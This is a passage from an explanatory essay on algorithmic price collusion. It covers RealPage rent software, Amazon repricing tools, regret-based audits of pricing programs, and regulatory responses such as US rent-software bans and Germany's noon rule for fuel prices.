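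Their last test compares the costs implied by two assumptions about how landlords set rents. Suppose two identical buildings cost the same to run. One charges $1,840 a month and is surrounded by buildings that use the same pricing software as it does. The other charges $1,800 and has no such neighbours. An economist who assumes that each landlord maximises only its own profit expects the same markup on both buildings, and must conclude that the first costs $40 more to run. An economist who assumes that users of the same software maximise their joint profit expects a higher markup on the first building, and can conclude that the costs are equal. The second assumption fits better, since a building's costs should not depend on its neighbours' software.

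Calder-Wang and Kim ran a more elaborate version of this comparison for ten cities, after estimating how renters of different incomes, ages and household sizes choose between apartments. For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximisation fit the data better than competition did, both among RealPage's users and, separately, among LRO's. The test statistics were 2.8 and 2.2, above the 1.96 threshold for significance. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of the two different programs. For the period after RealPage bought LRO, they could not statistically distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's clients from competition, probably because the two programs went on running separately.

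According to the Department of Justice's complaint, LRO relied mainly on landlords to enter information about competitors. The complaint's central charge about pooled private data concerns the other two programs. If the result for LRO means that its users also priced as though they had a common owner, pooling private data may not be necessary for such pricing, contrary to the simplest account of what went wrong.

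The test also does not show that anyone meant to coordinate. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms, and they list several ways such prices could arise. One is the same kind of misread sales data that led the two petrol stations to charge what a common owner would.

### Repricing on Amazon

The tools that sellers use on Amazon are usually much simpler. Many follow a rule such as "stay one cent below the cheapest rival". The economist Leon Musolff studied these tools in *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022). Two sellers with rules like this soon drive each other's prices down, so some sellers set their tools to return to a high price at intervals, often at night when few people are shopping. The rival's tool then raises its price to just below the new one, and the undercutting starts again from there. Calder-Wang and Kim cite this work alongside Brown and MacKay's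 as evidence that repricing tools can raise prices even though they typically can't learn. RealPage's programs are different because they are not built to follow a competitor's price.

In a 2023 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which products other online shops would reprice to match its own prices. Amazon then allegedly raised those prices and kept them high once the others had followed, which brought in more than $1 billion. Amazon replied that the commission had grossly mischaracterised the tool. It said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels, and that it ran the tool for a few years on some products but scrapped it when it didn't work as intended. If the allegation is right, a single firm raised prices across several shops because the others' software matched its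 prices so reliably.

### How large the effect is

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment priced with the software in 2019. They apply this to 4.2 million apartments across the country and give a yearly total of about $1.5 billion, but $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion a year. The paper does not explain the difference.

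In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost much higher, at $70 a month for each affected apartment, or $3.8 billion in 2023. Its economists worked for the administration that was suing RealPage at the time, which is a reason to check their assumptions but not to dismiss the estimate. Any such estimate depends heavily on which clients are assumed to coordinate. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure rises from $25 to $53 if all of RealPage's clients coordinate after the purchase of LRO, instead of each program's users coordinating separately.

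The estimates look less far apart as shares of the price that customers pay:

| Market | Estimated increase | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol, both of two stations using software (Assad and colleagues, 2021 draft) | 4 cents a litre | about 3% |
| US apartments using software, 2019 (Calder-Wang and Kim) | $25 a month | 1.4% |
| The same, if all RealPage clients coordinated | $53 a month | 3% |
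| US apartments using software, 2023 (White House economists) | $70 a month | 3–4% |
| Five online retailers (Brown and MacKay) | – | 5% |

The "almost 40%" given earlier for petrol was a share of the margin, which is only a small part of what a driver pays. Clark and Ershov note that economists have found increases of about this size when human managers coordinated petrol prices.

The 1.4% effect on rents is compatible with full coordination among the landlords who used rent software, because the software covered a minority of apartments. The economist John Connor found a median overcharge of 23% across hundreds of price-fixing cases, and someone who thinks the alarm about RealPage is exaggerated can point to that gap. But an ordinary cartel usually includes most of the sellers in its market. Calder-Wang and Kim's model implies that when a building raises its rent, about 79% of the tenants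 who leave go to homes outside the professionally managed buildings in the data. The other 21% go to another such building, and about a third of the apartments in those buildings used pricing software. So of every 100 tenants a landlord loses, perhaps seven end up with another user of any pricing program. Even a landlord who cared about those users' profits as much as its own would have little reason to raise the rent much. The effect would grow if more landlords joined.

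Calder-Wang and Kim also consider their estimate a lower bound, since it leaves out landlords who don't use the software but can charge more when their competitors do. The estimated increase varied widely by area. It was under $9 a month in a quarter of areas and above $36 in another quarter.

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, doubt that there is an overcharge to measure. They argue that sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder, because each can respond to current vacancies instead of an average. A full building also can't take in the tenants a neighbour loses, so landlords have less to gain from colluding when occupancy is high. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't explain why rents were higher and occupancy lower where more neighbours used the same program. It does give a reason to expect some benefit from RealPage's pooled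 data.

Harrington thinks the benefit and the overcharge may go together. A landlord who stops using the software can undercut those who still use it, but loses its demand forecasts. The better the forecasts, the more the supplier can add to its recommended prices before clients leave. A useful program would then be a better tool for coordination than a useless one, and evidence that it improves pricing would not rule out coordination.

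The $25 also captures only part of the software's effect on rents. It is the gap between two models of how landlords behave, and it leaves out the faster response to demand. In 2009, that response cut rents by more than coordination raised them, and users of the software in Seattle charged less than they would have without it. By 2019, when many more Seattle landlords had adopted the software, both coordination and the faster response were raising users' rents.

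## Limits on single pricing programs and why they miss the joint effect

Most proposals for limiting pricing programs call for checking one program or one seller at a time, which is convenient for inspectors because they need only one company's records. But the harm from a high price depends on what other sellers charge, and those records may contain little information about that.

### One seller's share of the harm

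The market in which Calvano and colleagues ran their simulations gives exact numbers for this. The usual measure of what buyers gain from a market is consumer surplus, the value they place on their purchases minus what they pay. In a logit market with a product quality of 2 and a scale of 0.25, the average surplus per potential customer is

0.25 × ln(1 + the sum, over all sellers, of exp((2 − price)/0.25))

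A seller that charges the competitive price of 1.473 adds exp(2.108), or 8.23, to the sum. One that charges 1.925, roughly the monopoly price, adds only exp(0.3), or 1.35. With two sellers at 1.473, the bracket is 1 + 8.23 + 8.23 = 17.46, and the surplus is 0.25 × ln 17.46 = 0.715. If one of them goes up to 1.925, the bracket shrinks to 10.58. If both do, it shrinks to 3.70. The same sum for ten sellers gives the second row:

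| Consumer surplus | All at 1.473 | One at 1.925 | All at 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.715 | 0.590 | 0.327 |
| Ten sellers | 1.106 | 1.084 | 0.669 |

The ten-seller row keeps the same two prices for illustration. They are not equilibrium prices, since ten sellers with a cost of 1 would compete the price down to about 1.28.

With two sellers, one price rise costs buyers 0.125 and two cost them 0.388, more than three times as much. With ten sellers, one rise costs buyers 0.022 and ten cost them 0.437. Each seller on its own therefore seems responsible for a twentieth of the harm, but the ten separate effects add up to only half of it. The other half appears only when the sellers raise prices together, because buyers can no longer switch to a cheaper seller.

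Suppose a regulator required every pricing program to carry a side-effect penalty that becomes prohibitive once the program's own price costs buyers more than 0.03. If the penalty is calculated as though rivals charge 1.473, a rise to 1.925 costs buyers 0.022, so all ten programs pass, and together their increases cost buyers 0.437. If it is calculated as though rivals already charge 1.925, the same rise costs buyers 0.097 and all ten fail. If the sellers raise their prices one after another and the calculation uses current prices, the first four pass and the fifth fails, even though it would charge the same price as the first four.

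Real programs seldom raise prices that far at once. If all ten raise prices together one cent at a time, and each compares its latest step with doing nothing, as in the stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues prefer, each step costs buyers about 0.001 and no program comes near the limit. A limit tight enough to stop these increases would also stop a seller from passing on a one-cent rise in its own costs.

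The same problem occurred in practice at German petrol stations, where margins in two-station markets rose only once both stations had pricing software. A test of the software at the first station to adopt it would have found no harm. The same test at the second station, given enough time, would have made that station's software look responsible for the whole increase, even though the increase also required the first station's software.

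### Auditing for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) makes the best-developed proposal for checking sellers one at a time. It would test each seller's regret rather than measure harm to buyers. Regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned by pricing differently while its rivals' prices stayed the same. When both petrol stations in the earlier example charge €1.72, either could have earned 90 cents an hour more by cutting its price to €1.69, so each station's regret is 90 cents an hour. When both charge €1.68, each station's regret is zero.

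The test deliberately excludes the rival's response to a price cut, although a station's owner may well be right that the rival would have responded within minutes. It does so because it is meant to detect high prices that are profitable only because a cut would bring retaliation. It also detects high prices that come from misread sales data. A station that charges €1.72 because its program underestimates how much drivers care about price has the same 90 cents of regret. The test doesn't require proof of a threat or an intention.

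A regret test can also catch high prices that a limit on harm misses. In the ten-seller market, all the sellers can satisfy a harm limit while charging 1.925. But each could more than double its profit, from 0.086 to 0.183, by cutting its own price to about 1.43, so they can't all pass a strict regret test. The regret test therefore becomes more sensitive where the harm from any one seller looks smallest. If no seller has any regret, every price is the best reply to the others, which is what makes prices competitive.

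The details matter, because there are two kinds of regret. Best-in-hindsight regret compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned throughout. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is stricter. It takes each price the seller used, looks only at the occasions when the seller used it, and asks whether some other price would have earned more on those occasions. In symbols, the average calibrated regret over T rounds is

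the sum, over each price p, of the largest value over q of (1/T) × Σ π(p) × [(q − c) × x(q) − (p − c) × x(p)]

where π(p) is the probability with which the program chose p in that round, c the seller's cost and x the quantity it would sell at each price. The inner sum runs over all rounds.

Hartline and colleagues show why checking for best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker kind, is not enough. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can tell which buyers place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while the second seller charges everyone 0.66. The first seller has no best-in-hindsight regret, because no single price would have earned it more than charging the two groups differently. But when it charged 0.66, it would have done better at 0.60, and calibrated regret detects this.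 The stricter test still lets sellers use what they know. A hotel may charge more on weekdays, when business travellers arrive, provided its weekday price is its best response to weekday conditions.

The problem can arise without private information. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in one model, for any price above the competitive one, two sellers can both charge at least that much all the time without best-in-hindsight regret. Its simulations of two common programs of this type nevertheless ended at competitive prices, so the theorem shows what the weaker condition permits, not what usually happens. But a rival may be able to bring about high prices deliberately. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a case in which one seller steers another's program into high prices for a sizeable share of the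 rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, neither has private information, and both pass the weaker test. The vulnerable programs favour whichever price has earned most since the start. Hartline explains their general weakness, which is that they keep relying on old totals after a rival has changed behaviour. A program without calibrated regret keeps a separate record for each action and detects the change sooner.

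### What the audit needs and what it can miss

An auditor needs three things from the seller's log for every round: the price charged, the quantity sold, and the probabilities with which the program picked among the possible prices. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices, which the log doesn't show. If a program charges €1.69 in one hour out of twenty, the auditor counts each sale at that price twenty times. Individual estimates are very noisy, but they are right on average.

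The 2024 version of the audit required programs to try every possible price now and then. The 2025 version drops this requirement and makes the least favourable assumption about prices the seller never tried. It assumes that sales would have been as high as at the nearest lower price the seller did try, or, if there is none, that every customer would have bought. A station that had held €1.72 for months without trying anything lower would fail, and so would one that had honestly held the competitive price of €1.68. Sellers therefore have to experiment with prices to pass the audit, which costs them some profit.

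These audits may also need a great deal of data. With 15 possible prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, and a tolerated regret of 5% of the highest price, the formula in both papers requires nearly 17 billion pricing decisions to guarantee 95% confidence. A petrol station that changes its price 20 times a day would need more than two million years to make that many. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a usable audit could presumably work with far less data. Still, Hartline and colleagues see the method as more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

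The seller's cost is a more troublesome gap, because the auditor usually knows only a range and passes any seller whose regret is low for some cost within it. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, where competitive prices would have been 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of 0.012, twice an example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor could not rule out a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. Similarly, in the petrol example, a station that pays €1.60 a litre looks perfectly competitive at €1.72 if the auditor has to allow for a cost of €1.66.

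Hartline and colleagues accept that someone would have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each trade, and suggest that suppliers of pricing software could log the costs that clients enter. Reasonable costs would be easier to establish for fuel than for most trades, since wholesale prices are public. They would be harder to establish for apartments, because much of the cost of letting an apartment today is giving up the chance to let it for more next week.

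In Brown and MacKay's example of unequal speed, the fast seller passes the audit because it always charges its best reply to the slow seller's price, even though its software made the high prices possible. The slow seller fails because a lower price would have earned it more if its rival had kept its own price unchanged. An audit confined to pricing programs might miss the slow seller, who could be setting prices by hand. By Hartline's definition, a seller who commits to a high price and waits for others to follow is not competitive, but he notes that nobody can distinguish that seller from one who has set a bad price.

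The audit has so far been tested on simulated sellers. Hartline's 2026 review reports no use of it on a real company's records.

### Banning rules that punish

In his 2018 article *Developing competition law for collusion by autonomous artificial agents*, Harrington proposed a more direct approach. American courts generally look for an agreement between competitors and do not treat tacit collusion by itself as illegal. One reason, given by Judge Stephen Breyer in a 1988 case, is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. An outsider can examine a pricing program's rule, however, but not a manager's reasons for not cutting a price. As Hartline and colleagues describe the proposal, the law would prohibit programs with certain properties, and investigators would look for those properties by reading the code or testing the program on made-up market conditions.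 Harrington defines collusion by its scheme of reward and punishment, so the obvious target is a rule that punishes a rival's price cut by cutting the firm's own price.

Reading the code would reveal little about a program that learns, since the code for Q-learning contains no instruction to punish anyone. A neural network is even harder to read. Hartline and colleagues argue that testing is limited too, because a commercial program takes in too many kinds of data for an investigator to try more than a tiny fraction of the combinations, and because a firm could hide the bad behaviour from the test. Volkswagen's cars, for example, polluted less during emissions tests than on the road.

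For simple programs the idea looks more practical. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) assumes that an auditor can stop the programs from learning and check what price each would set in any situation. The auditor then draws a map with a point for every combination of prices and an arrow from each point to the combination that would follow. In Calvano and colleagues' market the map would have 225 points. In simulations of Q-learning programs, two features of these maps rose and fell closely with the share of extra profit the programs captured: how many arrows lead straight to the prices where the programs settle, and how far the routes across the map pass through a single point. The second relationship would make sense if many different price cuts lead to the same punishment before prices recover.

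But making the map requires every competitor's program, so this already goes beyond inspecting one system. The map may also change if a program keeps learning after the inspection. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's evidence comes entirely from simulations, and Harrington's prohibition remains a proposal.

Even a perfect detector of punishment would miss several causes of high prices. Programs that misread their data can lead to high prices without punishing price cuts, and so can Brown and MacKay's fast seller.

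### Limiting what a program may see

If the problem starts with programs reacting to one another, a law could stop them from seeing rivals' prices. There is a good theoretical case for this. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) model sellers whose programs set prices based on a competitor's price, and who can occasionally replace those programs. In every equilibrium, both sellers expect to earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to or above the monopoly profit. These programs could not work without the rival's price as an input.

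But the programs that Baek and colleagues study reach high prices because they wrongly leave out rivals' prices, and a ban on using those prices would make that error mandatory. The same ban could therefore lower prices in a market of patient programs that punish rivals' price cuts, but raise them in a market of simple programs that would otherwise have learned from rivals' prices.

Existing laws mostly limit shared information. San Francisco, California and New York have passed such laws, so these limits, unlike the regret audit, have reached real markets. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that laws requiring programs to be independent may work against competitive pricing. Even if each program sees only its own results, those results contain useful information about its rival,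 because each program's past choices affect the other's profits. The paper proves that for any program without calibrated regret, and a broad class of opponents, there are games in which such information cannot be avoided.

The theorem proves less than the policy conclusion requires. It shows only that such games exist, and Hartline and colleagues cite models of price competition in which common learning programs do settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no such information remains. The theorem is a good argument against a law that would treat every statistical link between two programs as suspicious. But it gives little reason to object to a law that stops landlords from pooling their private lease records, because each landlord's program could still learn from its own results.

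### When only one seller complies

A conscientious company could install a pricing program that passes the strictest regret test, even without a law requiring it, and tell its customers so. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a program could still leave prices close to the monopoly level.

Their main model has two sellers, A and B, with identical products and no costs. Buyers all go to the cheaper seller and buy one unit in total at any price up to 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to zero because each seller would always want to slightly undercut the other. A installs a no-regret program, and B then decides how to price against it.

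The argument starts with a simple strategy for B, which ignores A and draws a price at random between 0 and 1 every day. A's program then faces an unchanging market, so it can avoid regret only by charging its best reply nearly all the time. If A charges p, it makes the sale whenever B's draw is higher, so it earns p × (1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25. B makes the sale on the other half of the days, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per day on average. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

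Presumably B can do better than pick prices out of a hat. But since buyers always take exactly one unit, the average price they pay equals the two sellers' combined profit. Any plan that earns B at least as much as random pricing therefore keeps the average price at 0.125 or higher, whatever else the plan involves. (The formal proof covers coarser price lists and guarantees only about 0.01, but the reasoning is the same.)

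A benefits as well. To earn a decent profit, B must charge a decent price fairly often, and on those days A could have made the sale by charging a little less. A's no-regret program must earn at least as much as always charging that lower price would have, so A has no strong reason to remove the program.

The last step is to find B's best plan, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed for lists of up to 200 prices. They have not proved that the pattern holds for every list. B picks its price at random, with a chance of about 0.37 divided by p that it is above any level p. A then earns roughly 0.37 at any price from 0.37 up to nearly 1. For example, cutting its price from nearly 1 to 0.50 would roughly double A's sales but halve what it earns on each one. If B adjusts its plan slightly, A's program settles near the top of that range, at 0.98 on a list of 100 prices. A makes the sale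 about 37% of the time. B makes it on the other days, at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, about three-quarters of the monopoly price.

B's plan can't contain a threat because it stays the same whatever A does, and it doesn't use A's price as an input. If A's program meets the stricter regret condition, no other plan, however elaborate, would earn B noticeably more in the long run. B would comply with both a ban on punishment and a ban on watching rivals, and A would pass a regret audit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove similar results for logit demand, provided buyers are sensitive enough to price. These results come from theory and computation, and nobody has shown a real seller exploiting a rival's program in this way.

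Hartline and colleagues replied in their 2025 paper that an audit of both sellers would catch B. With A at 0.98, B could have charged 0.97 every day and earned 0.97 instead of 0.37, so its regret is large. Oddly, the audit would fail B for charging too little. They add that prices cannot stay supracompetitive if both sellers are free of calibrated regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree and give their own proof for the simple model. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites the same result for markets where every seller meets the stricter condition.

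So the two sides agree on the mathematics, and the outcome depends on who has to comply. If A adopts the strict standard alone, its customers still pay 0.74, and its program has made high prices more attractive to B. If both sellers must meet the standard, prices become competitive. The standard then works as a uniform design rule. An inspector can still check one seller at a time, but buyers benefit only if every seller passes.

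The "pricing wrapper" proposed by the economists Chassang and Ortner would be one way to impose a regret condition. Each seller would attach this monitor to its program so that the two together satisfy the condition. But a shopkeeper could carry out B's plan with a table of random numbers and no program, so a rule that covered only software would not apply.

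## Rules for whole pricing markets

Competition law applies to sellers whether or not they use a program to set prices. But its main provision against high prices applies only where competitors have agreed on something, and most of the mechanisms described so far work without an agreement.

### Why the law needs an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. If the managers of two American petrol stations agreed on a price, they would break the law even if neither went on to charge it. If each station's program holds that same price because a cut would prompt the other to cut too, drivers pay just as much without any agreement between the stations. Courts therefore look for evidence beyond similar prices, such as a meeting, an exchange of private data, or a price rise that would make no sense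 for a firm acting alone. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, judges have dismissed complaints that describe only parallel behaviour, often before the plaintiffs can see any internal documents. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it still lets firms adapt to what they see their rivals doing.

Two American lawyers set out the main positions in the 1960s. Donald Turner argued that any sensible seller takes rivals' reactions into account, and that a court could stop this only by setting prices itself. Richard Posner replied that sellers who hold back from competing on price because they expect others to hold back too have in effect reached an agreement. He argued that they could comply with the law simply by competing, but courts have mostly sided with Turner.

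Germany has moved some way towards Posner's position. Since 2023 its cartel office has been able to act against a serious and lasting disturbance of competition, which can include uniform behaviour, without proving that any company broke the law. The fuel package of March 2026 simplified the procedure. Under Bundesgesetzblatt's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* (2026), the office may order any necessary behavioural or structural remedy if its other powers look insufficient. The disturbance must affect a nationwide market, several separate markets, or more than one market at once, so high prices at two petrol stations in a single town would not be enough, though the same pattern across hundreds of towns might be.

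### The case against RealPage

The American government could sue RealPage without stretching the law this far, because landlords had signed contracts with the company. The dispute was over what those contracts amounted to. The Department of Justice alleged two unlawful agreements under Section 1, one to share and use sensitive information and another to use the software to align rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, in which the company held at least 80% by its own estimate. The complaint quotes a landlord's remark about another RealPage product, which used subscribers' private data to suggest rents: "That's classic price fixing." Prosecutors would be unlikely to find such direct evidence in a case about two separate petrol-pricing programs.

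The department's settlement, filed on 24 November 2025 as a proposed court judgment, would stop RealPage from using competitors' non-public data when its software calculates a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company would have to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' rents, and stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. RealPage would pay no damages or fine, but would have to help the government with its case against the landlords.

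Anyone may comment on such a judgment for 60 days, and it becomes final only if a judge then finds that it is in the public interest. Companies that sign one usually promise to follow its terms while the judge decides.

The rule on training data may be a more important weakness in the judgment than the missing penalty, which critics can point to. Software recommends higher rents if it has learned how tenants respond when all its clients raise rents together, rather than when one building does so alone. Tenants' sensitivity to rent probably changes little in a year, so a model could learn the same response from last year's pooled data as from last night's. The age limit stops the software from responding to a neighbour's vacancies this week. Whether it also stops the software from pricing as a common owner would depends on how RealPage estimates tenants' responses, which the monitor would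 have to examine. The test results for users of Lease Rent Options, which relied mainly on information that landlords entered themselves, also suggest that limits on pooled private data may miss part of the problem.

Renters themselves began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described by Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover anyone who paid rent in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No.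 II)*.

By a rough comparison, the settlements fall far short of the estimated harm. At Calder-Wang and Kim's 2019 figure of $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, the overcharge over the 85-month settlement period would be about $8.9 billion. The settlements equal 4% of that, or about $86 per apartment before lawyers' fees, which is roughly three and a half months' overcharge. This assumes the 2019 figure held throughout, and the true overcharge could be zero if critics of the estimate are right. But if the estimate is even roughly correct, the landlords as a group kept most of what they gained.

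Government cases against the landlords continued after RealPage settled. The property manager Willow Bridge reached a deal in the federal case in July 2026 (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed in June to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Some governments have brought their own cases. Kentucky settled with the landlord Greystar in July (Law360, *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*), and the District of Columbia announced deals with two more landlords for $9.3 million in September (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

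People who think new laws are unnecessary can cite this record. The dominant supplier and many of the largest landlords settled cases brought under a statute from 1890, and no legislature had to define an algorithm first. But the settlements leave open whether sharing a pricing program is an agreement to fix prices. No jury found that it is, and a legal expert quoted by Strupp calls the outcome "not the final word necessarily". A new supplier that uses only public data would also have good reason to think that the 1890 statute does not cover it.

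### Bans on shared pricing software

Several legislatures acted without waiting for the courts. Since October 2024, San Francisco has banned the sale and use of software that processes competitors' non-public data to advise landlords on rents or on whether to leave apartments empty. The ban applies the same design rule to all such software, and it allows programs that use only public advertisements.

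New York's law, signed in October 2025, is broader. It targets software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning it collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, whether or not that information is private, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. This is closer to a market-level rule because it targets the use of one supplier by many competitors, which reduces the number of independent decision-makers. A landlord can still use pricing software, but not recommendations from a supplier that has combined several landlords' data.

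RealPage sued to block the New York law in November 2025. It argued that a recommendation is speech, and that a state cannot ban advice based on lawful public information merely because a computer gives it. The argument has some force against a law that covers public data. But price-fixing has always involved communication, and free-speech law has never protected it on that ground. If a court accepted RealPage's argument, other states would probably move towards San Francisco's narrower version, because a ban on sharing confidential data is easier to justify than a ban on using public data.

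California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. Nobody may use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy, or coerce another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a case under California's competition statute by lowering the barrier that *Twombly* raised in federal courts. A complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, but the plaintiff must still prove an agreement or coercion at trial.

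The coercion clause matters because a landlord who can freely reject a recommendation still decides independently, at least on paper, while one whose supplier punishes rejection does not. But managers reportedly accepted most of RealPage's recommendations anyway, and a program that landlords follow for convenience could have much the same effect on rents as one they are forced to follow.

| Measure | What it limits | Kind of rule |
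|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment (proposed) | One supplier's data and product features | Per-system constraint, though on a supplier with most of the market |
| San Francisco | Non-public data from competitors | Uniform design rule |
| New York | One program advising landlords whose data it combines | Market-level rule |
| California | Shared programs used with an agreement or coercion | Market-level rule, but narrow |

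These measures address competitors that get their pricing software from a common supplier, which was the problem the legislators faced. None of them would affect two petrol stations that use separate programs and keep prices high by tracking each other's posted prices.

There appears to be no published causal study of rents after any of the bans, so we don't yet know whether they lowered rents. Such a study will be hard to do because the estimated effect of coordination was only about 1.4% of the rent, and rents in a city like San Francisco can easily change by several times that in a year for other reasons. A good study would compare users of the software in San Francisco with users in similar cities that had no ban. That comparison is cleanest for the 13 months before the RealPage settlement, because later changes to the software and to landlords' practices elsewhere have made those cities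 less useful as a control. The New York and California laws will be even harder to evaluate because they took effect after the settlement.

### One price rise a day

The German noon rule is a cleaner test of a market-level rule because it restricts only the time at which prices may rise. It binds both station operators and any company that sets prices for them, so a chain can't avoid it by setting prices from head office. In its bill, the Bundestag's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket*, the government expected stronger competition to dampen prices.

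Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, tested that expectation with prices from nearly 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April 2026. This is the full version of the ZEW and DICE study mentioned earlier. For each station and day, it models the margin as

usual level of the station + β₁ × After + β₂ × Trend + β₃ × (After × Trend) + weekday and holiday effects

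where After is 0 before 1 April and 1 from then on, and Trend counts the days. The coefficient β₁ measures how far margins jumped on the day the rule began, beyond where the earlier trend would have taken them.

For petrol, the jump was between 5.7 and 6.4 cents a litre, depending on which controls the economists included. With all the controls, the range of statistical uncertainty is about 3 to 8 cents. A second version of the model, which estimates each day separately, shows a peak of about 8 cents in the first week, around Easter, and slightly less than 6 cents after that. For diesel, the estimates lie between 2.3 and 3.1 cents and could easily be due to chance, but they are too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the one for petrol.

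Margins rose more at small chains. Brands with fewer than 50 stations added 6.5 to 7 cents on petrol, and brands with at least 400 stations added about 0.8 cents less. Jung and colleagues suggest that large companies were more careful because regulators and the public watch them, but the gap is small compared with the rise in both groups. The petrol estimates show a rise 0.7 to 0.9 cents larger in eastern Germany than in the west, although the paper's introduction describes the effect as weaker or absent in the east. The south had the largest rise.

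The study has no control group, because the rule began at every station in the country on the same day. It assumes that margins would otherwise have stayed on their earlier path, which covers only two weeks of a war that began on 28 February. Fuel prices tend to follow wholesale prices up quickly and down slowly. If wholesale prices turned down soon after the rule started, margins would have widened for a while regardless of the rule. Jung and colleagues allow for some delay by averaging wholesale prices over three days, which may be too short. The hundreds of thousands of station prices also contain less information than they seem to, because they all come from the same 29 days.

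The data also lacked figures for litres sold, so a litre price at a quiet hour counts as much as one at a busy hour. This matters because the rule changed the daily pattern of prices. Before April, prices peaked seven or eight times a day. Now they jump at noon and fall until the next morning, and the cheapest hours run from about 7 a.m. to noon. Relative to midnight, the effect on petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. and 4 cents higher at noon. Drivers who moved their purchases to the morning therefore did better than the average suggests, though they may still have paid no less than before. Those who had to fill up in the early afternoon did worse.

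The government's first evaluation also found steadier prices over the day but probably no cheaper fuel, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. By then, the gap between pump and wholesale prices had returned to roughly its late-March level, which suggests that the rule failed to lower prices and that a lasting rise of six cents is unproven. The economics ministry has to report on the law after its first year in force, which should give economists a longer and calmer period to study.

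Politicians and the trade have been less patient. In November 2025 the Bundesrat (2025), which represents Germany's states, shared the cartel office's concern that frequent price changes were making prices less transparent. By September 2026 it was discussing whether to abolish the new rule, and the motorists' club ADAC wanted it gone, according to RTL's *Spritpreise* (2026). Just over two-thirds of the independent stations that answered a survey by their trade association also favoured complete abolition, according to *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). Their opposition is odd if the rule gave small chains the largest gains. The higher margins may not have lasted, or a higher margin per litre may help little if customers now come mainly in the cheap hours.

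In December, most of the economics ministry's round table wanted the rule abolished. The government could stop short of that and suspend it by decree. Under the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, doing so would require the consent of both the Bundesrat and the Bundestag, the elected parliament.

### How a timing rule can help sellers

A rule that allows only one rise a day but any number of cuts can discourage price cuts, because it makes the punishment for a cut last longer. Suppose the two petrol stations from the earlier example both charge €1.72, and each goes back to €1.68 within five minutes of a cut by the other. If one station cuts to €1.69 at 1 p.m., it gains less than eight cents before its rival responds. Each station then earns 80 cents an hour less than before. Without the noon rule, the two might be back at €1.72 after a couple of hours, and each would lose about €1.60. With the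 rule, neither can raise its price until the next noon, and each loses about €18.

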